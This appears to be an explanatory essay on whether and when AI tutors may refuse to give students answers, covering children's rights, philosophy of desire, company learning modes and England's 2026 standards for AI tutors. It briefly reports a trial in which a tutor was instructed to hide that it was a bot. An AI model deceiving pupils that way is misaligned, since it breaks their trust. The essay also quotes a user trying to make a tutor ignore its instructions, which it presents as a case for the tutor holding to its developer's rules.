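Autonomy matters even when people choose badly, because running your own life includes deciding what is worth your effort. Learners also know things about their goals and circumstances that a teacher may not. A student working at midnight knows whether the module matters to their career, whether they have a shift in the morning, and whether they have already tried the problem six times.

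There is also a legal argument for considering children's views. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) gives every child who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters affecting them. Governments must give those views "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". The UK has ratified the convention, but the United States has only signed it.

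Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children the right to be heard, not the right to decide, so a school can listen to pupils and still stop an AI tutor from giving full solutions. But the UN committee that oversees the convention said in 2009 that decision-makers should tell children the outcome and explain how they considered the children's views. A school that surveyed pupils about hints but never told them what it decided would not be following this guidance.

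### Why defer to the educator?

One reason to let teachers decide when a tutor may refuse is that they know which skills next month's lessons will need, which a 13-year-old usually doesn't. This reason is weaker where teachers' knowledge is unreliable, as it was when high school teachers ranked algebra problems by difficulty. Teachers also have a duty of care. They must answer to parents and the law for what happens to a pupil, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for a tutor they can't control.

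A third argument concerns classmates. Suppose pupils are competing for places in a top set, and that each pupil's overall benefit, in invented points, depends on what everyone does:

| | Classmates do their own work | Classmates take the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil does their own work | 3 | 1 |
| Pupil takes the answers | 4 | 2 |

A pupil gains a point by taking the answers, whatever the others do. But if they all take the answers, each ends up with 2 points instead of 3. The class might therefore vote for a tutor that refuses to give answers, even though each pupil would ask it for them. By refusing, the tutor would carry out the pupils' own agreement.

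But the argument works only if no pupil can get around the tutor's refusal. If some pupils have an unrestricted chatbot at home, they get 4 points while classmates who rely on the school's tutor get 1.

### Choosing to be refused

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and having a desire about your own desires. A student may want the solution and also wish they wanted to work it out. In Frankfurt's terms, this wish is a second-order volition only if the student also wants to act on the desire to work it out. His example of a wish that falls short is a doctor who wants to crave a drug, to understand addicted patients better, but doesn't want to act on the craving.

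Frankfurt also compared two addicts who take the same drug. One hates the craving but gives in to it, while the other is glad to have it. Only the first acts against their own second-order volition. Two students who ask a tutor for the answer may differ in the same way. Just over half the physics students in the Virginia Tech survey took solutions from language models more often than they thought best for learning, so at least some probably resemble the first addict.

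A learner's higher-order desire doesn't settle what a tutor should do. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and that Frankfurt hadn't shown why it should have more authority. A pupil might say they want to want hints because every adult around them praises effort. An educator who is sure that a student "really" wants to struggle can also use Frankfurt's distinction to justify almost any refusal.

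A safer approach is to let learners choose in advance. A student could set the tutor to give hints first, show a solution only after two attempts, and wait ten minutes before accepting a change to these settings. If the tutor later refuses a request under these settings, the refusal is not paternalistic, because the student agreed to it.

People do accept limits of this kind. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported in 2002 that when students on a course at MIT could set their own deadlines for three papers, most chose dates before the end of term. They did so even though they would lose marks for missing a deadline and gain nothing for submitting early. They still got lower grades than students whose teacher had set evenly spaced deadlines. Learners may likewise choose a useful limit but set it too loosely.

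A lock also needs an exit for situations the student didn't foresee, such as a hint that makes no sense. The delay helps because it gives a passing impulse time to fade but still lets a determined student through. Students must have a real choice about using the lock, so a school that sets it and asks pupils to click "I agree" hasn't obtained their consent.

### Who has authority over a child's education?

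Amy Gutmann, a political philosopher, argued in *Democratic Education* (1987) that parents, citizens acting through democratic government, and professional educators should share authority over children's education. With complete authority, parents could keep their children from learning about any other way of life, the state could impose one idea of the good life on everyone, and educators could ignore what families and citizens value.

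She set two limits on what they may decide. Nonrepression forbids using education to suppress rational discussion of different ideas of a good life or society. Nondiscrimination forbids excluding any educable child from an adequate education. A tutor can decline to multiply out a bracket without breaking either limit, but officials would violate nonrepression if they made it refuse to explain a political view they disliked.

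Under Gutmann's theory, a government could set minimum rules for AI tutors, teachers could adjust the amount of help, and parents could have a say in whether their child uses one. The theory explains why the developer shouldn't settle these matters alone, but not whose decision should stand when governments, teachers and parents disagree.

William Galston, another political theorist, objected to the kind of education Gutmann favoured. He argued that a liberal state must protect diversity, including families who live by faith or tradition, and so should not require schools to make children sceptical of their parents' way of life. An AI tutor that uses Socratic questioning isn't neutral either, because some parents may want a tutor that explains what is true and expects the pupil to learn it. Galston's objection is weak when the tutor asks about 3(x − 4), but stronger when it asks a pupil to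 justify a religious belief. Children also have interests that their parents may not share, which is partly why Article 12 gives them a voice of their own.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let people set

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all introduced optional learning modes in 2025. Students could switch ChatGPT's study mode on and off during a conversation, and at launch parents and teachers could not lock it on. Google let users select Guided Learning in Gemini and gave teachers a link to it that they could post in Google Classroom. Anthropic offered a learning mode first to universities, then to all Claude users as a style they could select.

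This is close to ideal for the university student and the adult with the photographs, but it leaves the choice to the 13-year-old, who wants the answers. A teacher who needs more control can write instructions for a custom version of the chatbot, but a pupil with an ordinary account can avoid them by opening a new chat.

In late 2026 the guided and standard modes were still separate. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies to investigate how AI affects how…* describes trials planned for 2027. In one, Year 10 pupils will revise science with the guided mode of Microsoft Copilot or Gemini, with the standard mode, or without AI, and take an unaided test one to two weeks later. Another will test how well Year 9 pupils judge when to leave a task to AI. If they judge this well, the case for locking the mode will be weaker.

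The companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in 2024, gave the example of a maths tutor whose developer wanted it to help students without giving away answers. If a user tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, it should keep teaching. This rule follows from a general order of authority, in which a developer's instructions outrank a user's, within limits that OpenAI sets. It applies whatever the user's age and whether or not hints work better than answers.

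Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is closer to Frankfurt's view. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. The constitution also requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. That is a sensible minimum for any tutor that refuses. Neither Anthropic nor Google bans homework answers in general. Google's public guidelines for the Gemini app have dealt mainly with harmful content, leaving teaching to the guided mode and to teachers' instructions.

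### Who benefits from a refusal?

Companies have commercial reasons both to answer and to refuse. A student who gets the answer immediately is likely to come back. But a tutor that replies with another question keeps the conversation going, and a company that measures success by minutes of use could mistake the extra time for good teaching. Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) reports that the British government is worried that education platforms use game-like features to increase screen time.

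When a school is the customer, teachers and administrators choose the product, so a tutor that withholds answers is easier to sell to them than one that does the homework. The podcast Edtech Insiders describes OpenAI and Google as competing for large American school districts, with OpenAI offering ChatGPT free to school educators through 2027. A company can sell a school a tutor that refuses to give answers while also offering the same pupils a chatbot that gives them answers at home.

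*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, by Google's LearnLM team, describes balancing short-term engagement with long-term learning as a central challenge. The team also thought that learners without a human teacher to guide them may more readily take the shortcuts they want.

### England's rules for refusing

England's Department for Education has answered much of this question for products used in schools and colleges. Its January 2026 standards, *Generative AI*, put hints before solutions and rule out complete worked examples by default, except in specific cases such as reviewing earlier work. Under the standards, pupils should need a teacher's approval, or at least face some obstacle, before switching to a mode that gives solutions more freely. A tutor that meets these standards could not normally give a worked example as its first reply, which was the compromise between learners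 and educators under several voting rules.

Products must also report to teachers when learners get the system to do their thinking. The department does not require products to ask the pupil first, although students in the earlier storyboard study liked the idea of asking permission before sharing certain data best. The rules on answers contain no exception for adults, even though colleges teach many adults.

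The standards also restrict developers. They forbid conversations designed to prolong use for engagement or revenue, persistent questioning without a clear teaching purpose, and deception of users. In a trial held before these standards, Google and Eedi instructed their tutor not to reveal that it was a bot, which would be hard to defend under the rule against deception.

Some rules are difficult to apply together. A tutor may show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt", but it may not threaten to withhold benefits from users who fail to complete certain actions. Calm wording probably separates a teaching rule from a threat. Someone must also decide whether a random number typed by a stuck pupil counts as a genuine attempt. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invited children, parents, educators and others to illustrate such edge cases in September and October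 2026. Contributors could show how a rule might apply but could not change it.

### AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils

In January 2026 the British government announced that it would develop AI tutors with teachers and technology companies and make them available to schools by the end of 2027 (*450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*). It wanted to give poorer pupils the kind of one-to-one help that richer families buy. In April it offered up to eight organisations £300,000 each to help build them (*Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*). The tools would cover English, maths, science and languages for pupils in Years 9 and 10, and schools would test them under teachers' supervision.

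The government chose eight suppliers in June to help develop AI tutoring tools, including Google, Pearson and Eedi. *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (Kenney, 2026) reports that PA Consulting replaced Google a few weeks later. The government declined to discuss the negotiations, but said it would not offer one supplier better terms than the others. There was still little detail on whether the tools would be chatbots or how closely teachers would have to supervise them.

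Several groups influenced the rules at different stages. The Education Secretary said in *Education Secretary speech at global AI safety summit* that her department had worked with firms such as Google and Microsoft on the first version of the safety standards. More than 1,000 pupils took part in school discussions before the 2026 update, and Connected by Data believes many of the changes reflect what they said. Hundreds of teachers are helping write example conversations and scoring criteria for new national benchmarks.

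*Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that human tutors asked the government in June to consult them before the launch of AI tools. They feared that the tools would lack human oversight and put children's safety at risk. Tutors have a financial interest in this dispute, but they also have experience of the work the software is meant to do.

The suppliers and schools are also designing a new standard for AI tutors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* states that the government will own this standard and share it with other companies, while suppliers keep the rights to their prototypes. The contracts don't cover the supply of finished tools, which the government would buy separately. So companies that hope to sell AI tutors are helping to define what makes one good. Sharing the standard reduces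 their advantage over competitors, but they still influence what it requires.

Responsibility for judging the tutors is divided:

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the product meet the safety standards? | The supplier, for now |
| Is the model accurate, age-appropriate and safe? | The government, using benchmarks developed with teachers |
| Did the pilot help pupils and teachers? | The suppliers report on this |
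| Should a school use the product? | The school |

Suppliers have a clear incentive to judge themselves generously. The EDDS Institute argued in evidence to Parliament that relying on suppliers' own reports and documents doesn't test whether products are safe in real conditions, and leaves schools responsible for risks they can't see. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) describes a government-funded pilot that found most companies' claims about their products impossible to substantiate.

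The government has proposed a stronger check, a certification scheme for ed tech. According to Schools Week's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026), the Department for Education would run the scheme and could make participation a legal requirement if too few companies joined. Certification would take the safety decision away from the supplier, but the department would be certifying tutors that the government had funded and promoted. The scheme would also focus on safety, and a tutor can be safe without teaching well. The government hopes to offer successful tools nationally from 2027, but the trials comparing guided and ordinary AI run through that spring and summer, so some schools may have to choose before the results are out.

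*Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) quotes a more basic objection from the sociologist Ben Williamson. He argues that plans for a national tutoring standard conflict with the idea that AI is a contested technology deserving "wider democratic deliberation". In Gutmann's terms, the government has consulted professionals about how the tutors should work without first asking citizens whether schools should have them. Ministers could reply that voters elected them to make these decisions, and that waiting disadvantages pupils who can't afford a human tutor.

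Those pupils also stand to lose the most from a bad refusal, because richer classmates can ask a paid human tutor when the AI tutor won't explain a step. The department's standards require a formal complaints process for safety problems, but that process may not cover a pupil who has made three honest attempts and received only another question. A button that sends the refusal to a teacher, who must reply, would let that pupil contest it.
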